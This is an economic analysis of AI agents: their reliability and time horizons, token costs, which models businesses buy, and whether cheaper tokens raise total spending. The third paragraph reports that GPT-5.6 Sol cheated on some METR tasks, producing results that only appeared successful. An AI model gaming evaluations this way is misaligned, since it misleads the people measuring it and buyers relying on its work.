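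| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. Metavert gives a doubling time of about 129 days for the 50% horizon, and METR says the 80% trend is very similar. A buyer who needs 80% success therefore waits roughly 9 to 14 months longer for an agent that can handle tasks of a given length. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

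The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is partly due to agents occasionally failing tasks that should be trivial, which flattens METR's curve. METR (2026) tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. That would cut the gap from tenfold to a little over fourfold.

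None of these models is the latest, and METR has struggled to measure newer ones, partly because only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some tasks. METR (2026) got a 50% horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted it as success. METR considers neither figure robust. An agent that only appears to have done the job has failed the buyer, and discovering that failure is expensive.

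A larger token budget lengthens the 80% horizon. On narrow hacking tasks, AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the best models' 80% horizon at about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. With 20 times the budget, the models could therefore complete tasks about seven times as long at the same reliability.

Rabanser and colleagues found less encouraging results on reliability when they tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and made some of the agents' software tools fail. Over 24 months of releases, the overall reliability score rose only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the assistant tasks.

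That seems to contradict McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models solved tasks within their reach more often on five of six benchmarks, because the two teams measured different things. Rabanser and colleagues tried to separate reliability from accuracy, and one part of their score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task. A model that succeeds 20% of the time gets the same 0.36 as one that succeeds 80% of the time, because both are equally inconsistent. The chance of failure in the buyer's rule is closer to what McFadyen and colleagues measured, and it is falling. The cost of a failure depends more on whether someone can predict it. Newer models' stated confidence is closer to their actual accuracy on average, but it hasn't consistently become better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

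### What long tasks cost

Failed attempts use compute too, and agents fail more often on long tasks. *Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) works out the consequences using a model by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in which each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If its half-life is one hour, it succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. If every failure means starting again, the agent's cost per success grows exponentially with task length, while a human's cost grows only in proportion, so the human is cheaper past some length.

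Stakenborg's conclusion that price cuts alone can't move this boundary much is a little too strong. If an attempt costs a tenth of what a human would charge, the agent is cheaper for tasks of up to 3.3 half-lives, and a further tenfold price cut doubles that limit to 6.6. But the next tenfold cut raises it by only 50%, while doubling the half-life always doubles the maximum task length. METR's data also fit the half-life model imperfectly. A constant half-life implies an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but the gap is larger for every AI model in the table above. Agents fail short tasks more often than a constant half-life predicts, and their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

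In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord also estimates what agents cost per hour of human work replaced, using a METR chart that shows how each agent's time horizon grew as it spent more on tokens. At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. They cost far more near the limits of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much, roughly $240 instead of $10. At its 1.5-hour horizon, o3 cost $350 an hour and still failed half the time.

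These results show that running an agent near the limit of its ability is very expensive. They are weaker evidence for Ord's other claim, that the hourly cost of the best agents is rising over time. He calls that evidence moderate because he had data on only a few models, all from 2025 or earlier, and METR had apparently estimated some of OpenAI's prices. Whether hourly costs are rising at the frontier remains in dispute.

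The number of tokens per task is easier to measure. Bai and colleagues found that a coding agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning problem. Most were input tokens, because the agent sends the whole history of the job back to the model at every round. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, the history after 50 rounds is only 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed more than 2.5 million in total. Sellers charge less for text the model has already processed, so the gap in cost is smaller than the gap in tokens. The agent also does more than a chatbot, since it delivers a finished repair to a program. Still, a user's switch from chat to agents can raise token use far more than any plausible growth in the number of chats.

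Long histories also increase the chip time needed to generate each token. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips can generate about 40 times as many tokens per second for requests with 8,000 input tokens as for requests with 128,000, partly because of memory limits.

The cost of a run is also hard to predict. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the most expensive of four runs at the same problem cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a smaller difference, 1.34-fold, when it reran identical programming tasks, and none of the ways it tried writing the instructions narrowed the spread.

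### When a better model saves compute

Better models can also reduce the compute needed for a job. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer output tokens for the tasks they solved in four of six benchmarks, the exceptions being FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 combined high accuracy with low cost, while Kimi K2 had the highest cost and the lowest accuracy. On average, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the ranking was much the same on problems that every model solved. Weak models also waste tokens on problems they can't solve. Kimi K2 used about two million more tokens on problems that no model could solve than on problems that all of them solved, while the increase for the two GPT-5 models was under half a million.

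Fewer failures also mean fewer retries. If someone can tell when an agent has failed, one that succeeds half the time needs an average of two attempts per success, and one that succeeds 90% of the time needs 1.1. If the better agent also uses half as many tokens per attempt, and each token takes the same compute, its compute per finished job falls by 72%. Total compute then rises only if buyers get more than 3.6 times as much work done. The same condition applies to any rebound effect, and greater reliability doesn't guarantee that buyers will meet it.

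Newer models can do new jobs as well as do old ones more cheaply, which supports the case for continued growth in compute spending. McFadyen and colleagues found that later models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks, while tokens per task fell less consistently. Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI finds that the minimum number of tokens an agent needs to solve a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, at least in hacking and software work, though individual tasks vary widely.

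Newer models also gain more from a large token budget. Increasing the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised one recent model's 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, a larger gain than older models got from the same increase. In an Epoch AI test in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. At GPT-6 Astra's input price, without discounts for repeated text, a billion tokens costs $10,000, about the same as two weeks of an engineer's time at $120 an hour.

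## Do buyers in fact choose the best models?

An agent that costs as much as an engineer makes sense only for some jobs, so sensible buyers will sometimes choose cheaper models. Economists call such products vertically differentiated, meaning that buyers agree on which is better but differ in how much the improvement is worth to them. Models also differ horizontally, in that one may suit programmers and another translators even if their overall scores match.

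Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen gave the standard account of vertical differentiation in *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978). Each buyer puts a value θ on a unit of quality, so a product of quality *q* at price *p* leaves that buyer better off by θ × *q* − *p*. Someone choosing between two products should take the better one only if:

**θ × quality gap > price gap**

The buyer's rule for reliability is a special case in which quality is the success rate and θ is the cost of a failure. The cut-off, which is the lowest θ at which the better product is worth buying, equals the price gap divided by the quality gap. In the made-up example below, a frontier model scores 0.7 and costs $2 per job, and a mid-tier model scores 0.5 and costs $0.50.

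| Situation | Price gap | Quality gap | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1.50 | 0.2 | $7.50 |
| Both prices fall tenfold | $0.15 | 0.2 | $0.75 |
| Mid-tier model improves to 0.6 | $1.50 | 0.1 | $15.00 |
| Both changes together | $0.15 | 0.1 | $1.50 |

Buyers are more likely to choose frontier models as prices fall, but less likely to as cheap models improve. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, puts mid-tier models at 90% of flagship capability for a sixth of the cost. At that ratio, a buyer who chooses a $6 flagship over a $1 mid-tier model pays $5 more for the last 10% of capability.

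In Mussa and Rosen's model, a monopolist holds down the quality of its cheap products so that its best customers don't trade down. An AI developer with close rivals would struggle to do this, because a rival could sell those customers a better cheap model.

### What buyers chose in 2025

Demirer and colleagues have the most detailed record of which models people choose. They tracked each model's daily use on OpenRouter from January 2025 and matched it to the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks. Only about half of the models had scores, but those models accounted for 87% of tokens.

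The researchers also had records from Microsoft's Azure cloud showing what individual firms used between July 2023 and June 2025. Azure's customers are probably older and larger companies than OpenRouter's, but the only widely used models Azure offered were OpenAI's. Azure's AI service handled about 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, roughly as many as OpenRouter handled in all of 2025. Neither source covers chatbot subscriptions or tokens that companies buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

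The average price paid on OpenRouter hardly changed during 2025, but the quality of the models people bought rose. The median token came from a model scoring 0.30 in January and from one scoring 0.44 by the end of the year. GPT-4, which was the best model on sale for about a year, scores 0.24. The price of any given score was falling fast, so buyers could have paid far less for January's quality. On average, they bought better models instead, as the quality argument predicts.

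Buyers still mostly chose models well below the best, though. In December 2025, at least nine tenths of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or lower, while the top model scored more than 0.7. Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap on Azure and concluded that, for many uses, the extra intelligence doesn't seem to justify the price.

Buyers probably got some of the rise in quality without choosing to pay for it. Customers who accept each update often get a higher-scoring model for the same price. The median score doesn't separate these customers from those who would have paid extra.

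Price is also a poor guide to quality. Across 152 models, each extra point on the index (out of 100) was associated with a price about 4% higher, so a model scoring 70 would cost nearly three times as much as one scoring 44. But the score explained only a tenth of the variation in prices, and models with the same score could differ in price by up to a hundredfold.

Much of that difference is between open and closed models. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed models with the same score. Yet open models' share of OpenRouter tokens was about 25% in January 2025, peaked at 45% in August and was back at 25% in December. If buyers cared only about price and test scores, they would have little reason to pay nearly eight times as much for a closed model.

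The tests may miss something that buyers value, or buyers may distrust open models because of weaker brands, privacy worries or poor customer support. Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop after August to closed models from xAI such as Grok Code Fast 1, which was built to be fast and cheap, so buyers weren't switching to the best models.

### What a new model does to the old ones

In Ding's version of the argument, almost all demand moves to each new best model. Customers abandon old models quickly. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens, and none of them existed in February. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the most popular models early in the year, had a negligible share by the end.

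But much of the visible switching is between models from the same company. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew its traffic from 3.5 Sonnet and barely affected GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 4 Sonnet then drew its traffic from 3.7, but many customers kept using 3.7 even though the better model cost the same. Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge share of tokens within a week, helped by a coding app that offered it free, but use of Claude 4 Sonnet continued on its previous trend.

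Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was a frontier model when it came out, so its launch is a fairer test of Ding's claim. The model gained share over time while demand for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek's V3 levelled off, but Demirer and colleagues saw no sudden change when it was released. The clearest evidence for Ding's claim comes from Azure. The share of firms there using the two most popular older models fell steeply as soon as GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, though those firms had few models from other companies to choose from.

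Buyers can now upgrade within a model family very quickly. Vercel (2026), which runs a service similar to OpenRouter, reports that one model launched in mid-June accounted for 76% of its family's tokens that month, despite being available for barely two weeks of it. The previous fastest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, didn't reach a similar share until its second month.

Ding was therefore right that customers leave old models quickly, but wrong to expect nearly all of them to switch to frontier models. Many people upgrade to the newest version of a cheap model, and some don't upgrade at all. In late 2025, the most popular model for trivia and for marketing was still an older version of Gemini.

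Ding's claim fits flat-fee subscriptions much better than it fits these marketplaces. Subscribers who pay the same whichever model they choose should pick the best one, even if it is only slightly better. Under usage-based billing, the choice of model affects what they pay. GitHub switched its coding assistant, Copilot, to usage-based billing in 2026, and Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reports that the true cost of heavy use shocked GitHub's customers.

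### Trading down in 2026

In mid-2025, few firms divided their work among models by difficulty. About half of Azure's customers used a single model in a given month, and most of the others gave more than 90% of their work to one model. In 2026, companies began to manage their choice of models more actively.

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, tracks the tokens that some of its American customers buy. It counts Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as frontier models. These models' share of tokens rose during July, peaked at 53% in August and fell to 45% by early September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). The growth in volume came from mid-tier models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series.

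Part of the explanation is that companies took the decision away from individual staff. Some told Ramp they had introduced company-wide defaults to reduce the use of frontier models, because standard models still performed very well and cost less. A default gives the choice to someone who sees the bill, whereas an employee who doesn't pay it has the same incentive as a flat-fee subscriber to pick the best model every time.

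Other companies capped spending. Uber limited employees' use of AI after spending its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in four months. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to link the rising bill to more useful features for customers, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026). A cap, unlike a default, still lets staff use the best model, but every expensive request leaves less money for the rest of the month.

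Specialised models offer another way to spend less. *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) describes Jev, a model that the start-up TypeSafe AI designed to use few tokens on particular business tasks. One percent of the firms on Ramp adopted it within a month. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, expects such models to threaten revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic.

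It is less clear whether companies are also moving to open models. In *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026), Steve Hou of Silicon Data, a firm that tracks token prices, attributed part of the fall in average prices to "smart routing away from frontier models toward open models". Routing means sending each request to the cheapest model that can handle it.

Ramp's customers rarely trade down to open models. In August only 6.4% of those paying for AI used a platform that serves open models, and such platforms also sell closed ones. Kharazian (2026) estimates in *Addressing myths on business AI spend* that open models account for 1% of business AI spending, excluding models that companies run on their own machines. Most trading down on Ramp must therefore be from one closed model to another, often from the same developer. Kharazian thinks open models matter more because they limit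 what the big developers can charge, much as budget airlines hold down fares on routes where they carry few passengers.

### Claude Fable 5 and the autumn recovery

Claude Fable 5 was a good test of how much companies would pay for quality, because it was the best model on the market and cost roughly twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. In about its first month, it made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Fable tokens therefore cost about twice as much on average as Anthropic's other tokens. Sol accounted for 25% of OpenAI's tokens.

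One month of sales is too little evidence for Ramp's conclusion that Fable 5 had revealed an upper limit on what businesses would spend. Customers can take weeks to switch to a new model, and Anthropic's customers already had a capable, cheaper alternative in Opus. On the other hand, Ramp's sample over-represents technology companies, so take-up among other businesses was probably even lower.

After losing share earlier, frontier models, which now include GPT-6 Astra, increased their share of spending from 67.7% to 69.5% in October (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). These figures can't be compared directly with the 45% share of tokens, because frontier tokens cost more. If 45% of tokens and 67.7% of spending describe the same purchases, frontier tokens cost on average about 2.6 times as much as other tokens. At that ratio, October's share of spending corresponds to about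 47% of tokens.

That estimate is rough because the ratio may have changed. Astra's higher list price could also have raised the frontier share of spending even if companies bought no more frontier tokens.

Experienced customers seem to prefer expensive models. Kharazian grouped firms by how long they had been buying AI and defined frontier models as those costing more than $15 per million output tokens. They accounted for 25.2% of a firm's AI spending after the first month in which it spent $100, and 64% by month 21. Kharazian therefore attributes companies' lower bills to price cuts across the whole range of models rather than a switch to lightweight ones.

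Some of that rise may come from how "frontier model" is defined. OpenAI's GPT-5 was too cheap to count as one, but its successor, GPT-5.5, does. A firm that always bought OpenAI's newest model would therefore appear to have switched to a frontier model.

Firms that have been buying AI for 21 months are also early adopters, and probably do more demanding work with it than most. The data group firms by experience, not size, so the evidence about large enterprises is only indirect. Still, the data are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies start with the best model and learn over time that they don't need it.

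### Why OpenRouter and Ramp disagree

Frontier models look much less popular on OpenRouter. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated in 2026 that 84% of tokens there came from models that weren't state of the art. The six models that handled most of those tokens performed about 77% as well as frontier models, at 2.5% of Fable 5's price.

| Source | What counts as frontier | Frontier share |
|---|---|---|
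| Tunguz, OpenRouter, 2026 | State-of-the-art models | 16% of tokens |
| Ramp, August 2026 peak | Opus, Fable and Sol | 53% of tokens |
| Ramp, early September 2026 | Opus, Fable and Sol | 45% of tokens |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra | 69.5% of spending |

The biggest reason for the gap is probably OpenRouter's mix of customers. OpenRouter charges a 5.5% fee when users buy credits, so a company that wants only Claude can save money by going straight to Anthropic. Those who stay tend to want to compare or mix models, and they are more likely to choose a cheap one.

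Ramp's token figures come from firms that have connected their AI accounts to its spending software. In the week ending 23 October, Anthropic and OpenAI supplied 97% of those firms' tokens, Google 1.3% and DeepSeek 0.2% (Ramp, 2026). Google's cheap Flash models and the open-weight models, which make up much of OpenRouter's traffic, are therefore almost absent from the sample. Ramp warns that the token sample isn't representative even of its own customers' AI spending.

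The two sources also define the best models differently. Ramp counts a whole product line as frontier, so Opus qualifies even though Anthropic sells Fable as a better model. Demirer and colleagues used a much stricter standard, comparing the model used for each token with the single best model on sale.

The results also depend on whether we count tokens or dollars, because a small share of expensive tokens can account for most of the spending. On Vercel's service, the four leading American AI developers received 95% of spending in June 2026. Ramp's spending figures are more useful for forecasting revenue, while OpenRouter's data is better for seeing what software developers choose when every model is equally easy to access.

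Companies can use frontier models more even as those models' share of tokens falls. According to 许's *AI交易裂缝扩大*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Goldman Sachs estimated in September 2026, partly from OpenRouter data, that total demand for tokens had grown about 18-fold since the previous December. Demand for the most profitable frontier models grew only half as fast, which is still a very large increase in less than a year.

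### Which uses pay for quality

Programming is the clearest case of buyers paying for quality. In the 30 days to early December 2025, programmers on OpenRouter used models with an average score of 0.51, the highest of any category. Science came next at 0.47, while trivia averaged 0.37 and translation 0.32, the lowest of any category. Even so, the concentration index for translation implies that a single developer supplied at least three quarters of the tokens.

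Prices vary more than scores. Users working on search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results) paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, compared with $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. Demirer and colleagues describe the high-paying categories as high-stakes, but that doesn't fit the low figure for legal work, since a mistake in a contract can cost far more than a badly placed web page.

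One possible explanation is that developers use cheap models to sort large numbers of legal documents and leave the important judgements to lawyers. If so, the price reflects how easily someone can catch an error before it does harm, as the buyer's rule predicts. Legal users were also among the quickest to adopt new models, so wanting the latest model is different from being willing to pay a high price for it.

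Ramp's breakdown by department shows a similar pattern in who spends most. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Kharazian could classify in October 2026, though their spending had fallen from its summer peak. Customer service's share grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. A chatbot that answers routine questions has to be quick and cheap, and Kharazian thinks such work is a good candidate for models below the frontier.

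If AI use keeps growing faster in customer service than in engineering, frontier models' share of spending could fall even if no engineer switches to a cheaper model. Image and video generation may raise total spending because it costs more than generating text or code, but so far companies use it mainly for advertising and social media.

### A few very heavy users

Firms vary enormously around these averages. Kharazian reports that, among the companies Ramp tracks, 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. The October 2026 figures show how far apart the groups are.

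| Firms paying for AI | Median spending per employee per month |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | $10,200 |
| Top 10% | $801 |
| Median firm | $16.32 |

The median firm in the top 1% spends about 625 times as much on AI per employee as the median firm overall. The typical firm could therefore use cheap models without much effect on total spending, as long as the heaviest users kept paying for better ones.

A small share of all Anthropic's customers also supplies much of its revenue. The Wallstreetcn report cites estimates by the market research firm YipitData that the top 1% of customers supplied 46% of Anthropic's revenue in August 2026, up from 25% a year earlier. According to Anthropic's prospectus, two unnamed customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025.

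Most heavy users are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, so a fall in start-up funding could hit many of them at once. Some of their money comes from investors who also fund AI developers. The investment firm Coatue co-led a $2.3 billion funding round for Anysphere, which buys Claude tokens for its coding tool Cursor, and three months later co-led a $30 billion round for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anysphere's purchases count as demand for good models, but they depend partly on investors' willingness to fund the company.

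Short-term movements in the figures are unreliable because so few firms are involved. Fortune (2026) reported that the top 1% cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, from $7,976 in July to $7,205, based on Ramp's first estimate. Ramp later revised the August figure to $8,568, which is higher than the July figure in that comparison. The apparent cut may only have reflected bills that hadn't yet reached Ramp's records.

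## Do lower prices raise total spending by themselves?

The average price that businesses paid for AI tokens roughly halved between the spring and autumn of 2026. The firms that Ramp tracks used many more tokens, but in August and September they spent about as much on them as before. This is close to what we would expect from the short-run elasticity of 1.11 that Demirer and colleagues estimated, at which halving the price raises spending by only 8%. For the market as a whole, the short-run elasticity is probably below one.

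### How the elasticity estimates work

Demirer and colleagues needed prices that varied while quality stayed the same. They found such prices among open-weight models, which several companies often sell at different prices. In late 2025, 14 open-weight models had at least ten sellers each. Closed models were unsuitable because their few sellers charge nearly identical prices.

Each of the 32,539 observations gives the number of tokens that one company sold of one model on one day. The researchers related the logarithm of tokens to the logarithm of price, which gives the elasticity directly. They controlled for each seller's speed, its delay before answering and the maximum length of text it accepts. The 95% ranges below are based on their standard errors.

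| What the comparison holds constant | Elasticity | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 | 0.37–0.73 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 | 0.71–1.45 |
| The model on that date, and the seller's usual sales of that model | 1.11 | 0.68–1.54 |

The first version compares different models on the same day. Good models tend to be both expensive and popular, which hides part of the effect of price, so its estimate of 0.55 is too low. The second version compares sellers of the same model, but a cheap seller may also be better in ways the data don't capture. The third uses changes in sellers' prices relative to one another. Its range runs from well below one to well above one, so it doesn't establish that even a single seller gains revenue by cutting its price.

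A seller's elasticity is also larger than the market's, because a seller that cuts its price takes customers from its rivals. Suppose two companies each sell 50 million tokens a day of the same model at $1 per million, and one cuts its price by 10%. At an elasticity of 1.11, its sales rise to 56.2 million tokens a day. If 5 million of the extra tokens came from the other company, total use rises by only 1.2 million. If both companies had cut their prices, nobody would have had a reason to switch, and total use might have risen by 2.4 million tokens, or 2.4%, which implies a market elasticity of a little over 0.2.

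The 5 million is a made-up figure, and nobody knows the true proportion. The strictest version of the estimate can't be used to measure it, because that version controls for everything that affects a model on a given day, so a price cut by every seller at once would not affect the result.

Some of the measured response to price may come from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers. Customers can pick a seller or leave the choice to the software, which takes price into account. When a seller cuts its price, the software can send it more requests even though no customer has reacted. The measurement may also understate how sensitive buyers are to price. If sellers raise prices when they are busy, high prices will coincide with high sales.

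Zhang and colleagues estimate how price affects a model's share of tokens, and their result corresponds to an elasticity of roughly 0.7. This estimate also measures switching between models, so it gives no reason to expect a market elasticity above one.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run, but they leave the long run open. A company may take months to decide whether to use AI for a job and to build the software for it. Responses to day-to-day price changes can't capture such decisions, which may depend on how far prices have fallen over a year. Demirer and colleagues note that the huge growth in token use is consistent with a larger long-run response.

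Token use may also grow for reasons other than falling prices. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that analysts at the consulting firm Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token use grew by 450%. If the price fall had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 2.5. But the analysts attribute the growth to companies feeling compelled to upgrade their models and to agents that use more tokens per request.

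### A price index mistaken for total spending

In June 2026 an index published by Silicon Data seemed to strongly support the Jevons paradox. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that the index "tracks total spending" on language models and had roughly doubled since late 2025, while the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023. He called this "Jevons paradox in action" in *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* (2026), and Rogelberg repeated the claim in Fortune a few days later.

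The name of the LLM Token Expenditure Index causes confusion because the index is an average price, in dollars per million tokens. Phillips describes it as a volume-weighted benchmark of token prices and quotes Silicon Data's own head of research, Steve Hou, who attributed its later fall to cheaper models and price cuts. Salas, in *LLM Token Expenditure Index*, likewise describes it as the average price the market pays across more than 400 models.

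Salas says, however, that the average is weighted by expenditure. In the earlier two-year example, the average price is $2.80 when weighted by volume but $7.43 when weighted by expenditure, because the expensive tokens account for most of the money. An expenditure-weighted index would overstate the level of prices, but it would still measure prices.

The average token cost twice as much in May as in late 2025. Sellers rarely raise the price of an existing model, so most of the increase must have come from customers moving to more expensive ones. GPT-5.5, for example, launched at three to four times the price of GPT-5. The shift supports the argument that buyers pay for quality, but it is poor evidence for a Jevons paradox, which starts with a fall in price.

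Companies were spending more, as Slok said. Ramp found that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026. But by Silicon Data's measure, the average price was rising when spending increased in the spring.

### Cheaper tokens and flat spending

Silicon Data's index fell 54%, from a peak of $2.07 per million tokens in late May to below $1 by late October. Ramp's index, which covers OpenAI and Anthropic, peaked earlier, at $1.22 in late February, and had fallen 48% by late October, Phillips reports. In its September report, Ramp had put the peak at $1.15 in March, so the exact figures depend on the version of the series.

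Token use kept rising, but spending by businesses that use Ramp was flat for two months in a row, which Kharazian said was a first. Spending then grew 1.65% in October, to a new peak, and 0.6% in November, according to his latest figures. In November, spending on Anthropic rose 5.5% and spending on OpenAI fell 6.2%. The Thanksgiving holiday probably held down that month's total.

Lower prices alone seem to have reduced total spending, which means the price elasticity of demand was below one. Spending stayed flat as prices fell, even though two other changes should have raised it at any given price. The share of businesses on Ramp that pay for AI rose from 55.2% in August to 56.8% in October, and better models came out.

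That conclusion would be wrong if something else, possibly the summer holidays, was holding demand down. Spending per employee in the top 1% of firms did fall in August, as Fortune reported, although the original figures were too low. The revised figures show a 13% drop from $9,873 in July. By October these firms were spending more than in July, so the drop was temporary.

A second possibility is that firms' spending grows more slowly as they gain experience. Kharazian reports that a typical firm's AI spending grows by an average of 23.6% a month in its first year but by 6.8% a month by month 18. Over a year, the first rate would multiply spending nearly 13-fold, and the second would slightly more than double it.

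Staff time may also limit AI use. Businesses used 6.3% of their weekly tokens on Sundays in the third quarter of 2026, down from 9.8% in late 2025. The newer figure is about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. Kharazian infers that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours. If so, cheaper tokens can't raise use much until staff have time to supervise more work or models need less supervision.

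It is unclear whether the heaviest AI users are holding back on spending. At the end of November, Kharazian said the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest (quoted in Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). In October, though, median spending per employee had risen 9% among the top 1% of firms and hardly at all among the top 10%.

Ramp's weekly figures give some idea of how much changes in price and use can differ between sellers. Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October, total token volume rose 37% and total spending rose 9%. Combining these totals with each company's share gives the changes in volume and spending below.

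| Company | Average price | Token volume | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | down 42% | up 27% | down 14% |
| Anthropic | down 16% | up 46% | up 28% |

OpenAI's average price fell much further than Anthropic's, yet its volume grew more slowly. The two weeks may be unrepresentative, because GPT-6 Astra had come out in September and many customers were probably trying it. The price column also shows somewhat steeper falls than the other two columns imply. Over all of October, token spending grew 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, so the weekly figures are a poor guide to which company was winning. They are still evidence that price was not the main thing determining how much customers used.

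### Why the average price fell

Average prices fell in 2026 for at least three reasons: developers cut list prices, customers moved to cheaper models, and agents produced more of the repeated text that sellers discount. The elasticity formula describes only the first.

Broad list-price cuts came fairly late. In July, Kharazian's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* noted that they had not yet happened. In September, Ramp reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both made a series of cuts over the previous month. Anthropic also cancelled a planned price increase for its mid-tier Sonnet 5, from $2 and $10 to $3 and $15, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

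Silicon Data's index was already falling by June. Fortune reported that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, attributed the early decline to a split between a few technology companies that could afford frontier AI and everyone else, who used cheaper AI. By August the index stood at $1.62, according to Okoone's *AI token spending has fallen 20% from its may peak*. About a third of the proportional fall between May and October therefore came before most of the list-price cuts and must have had other causes.

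Switching to cheaper models also lowers the average price, and it probably matters more for Silicon Data's index, which includes open-weight models, than for Ramp's. Frontier models' share of tokens on Ramp fell from 53% to 45% in late summer. If a frontier token costs 2.6 times as much as another token, that shift lowers the average price by only 7%. In October, frontier models' share of spending rose while the average price fell another 21%. Kharazian argues that price cuts explain the fall better than a move to lightweight models does. That looks right for Ramp's customers, except that it leaves out the effect of repeated text.

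Agents resend the job history at every round, and sellers cache, or store, that history and charge much less for it. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, told Phillips that because of this discount, longer agent sessions were contributing to the fall in average prices.

The effect can be very large. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, it charged $10 per million tokens for new input and cut the price of cached input to $0.25, according to AllMind. If each round of a session adds 2,000 tokens of new text, the input costs are as follows, ignoring output and any charge for storing the text.

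| Rounds in the session | Input tokens processed | Bill | Average price per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | $0.02 | $10.00 |
| 10 | 110,000 | $0.22 | $2.02 |
| 50 | 2.55 million | $1.61 | $0.63 |
| 100 | 10.1 million | $4.48 | $0.44 |

List prices are the same in every row, but the average price falls by 96% as the session gets longer. An analyst who compared the last two rows would see a 30% lower price and four times the use, and would infer an elasticity of nearly 4. So when sessions are getting longer, comparing average prices with token volumes makes buyers look more sensitive to price than they are.

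Cached tokens make up a large share of the tokens businesses buy. Ramp found that in April 2026 businesses paid an average of $1.42 per million tokens for GPT-5.5, although its list price is $5 for input and $30 for output. Firms paying list prices could have bought at most 28% of their tokens at the full rate, even if cached tokens were free. Negotiated discounts would raise that limit, but only very large ones would mean that cached tokens were a small share. Businesses paid more for GPT-4o, a much older model, at $2.31 per million tokens, probably because fewer of its tokens came from agents.

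Cached text's share of token use also varies between companies. Ramp treats this share as a sign of agent use and finds that it is less than half as large for Google as for its rivals. A seller's average price can therefore be low because its customers run long agent sessions, even if its list prices are high.

Changes in how models split text into tokens distort the figures further. According to AllMind, which quotes Anthropic's price list, Claude models from version 4.7 onwards produce about 30% more tokens from the same text. A customer who upgrades from an older model at the same list price therefore pays about 30% more to process the same document, but appears in the usage data to be buying 30% more AI at an unchanged price.

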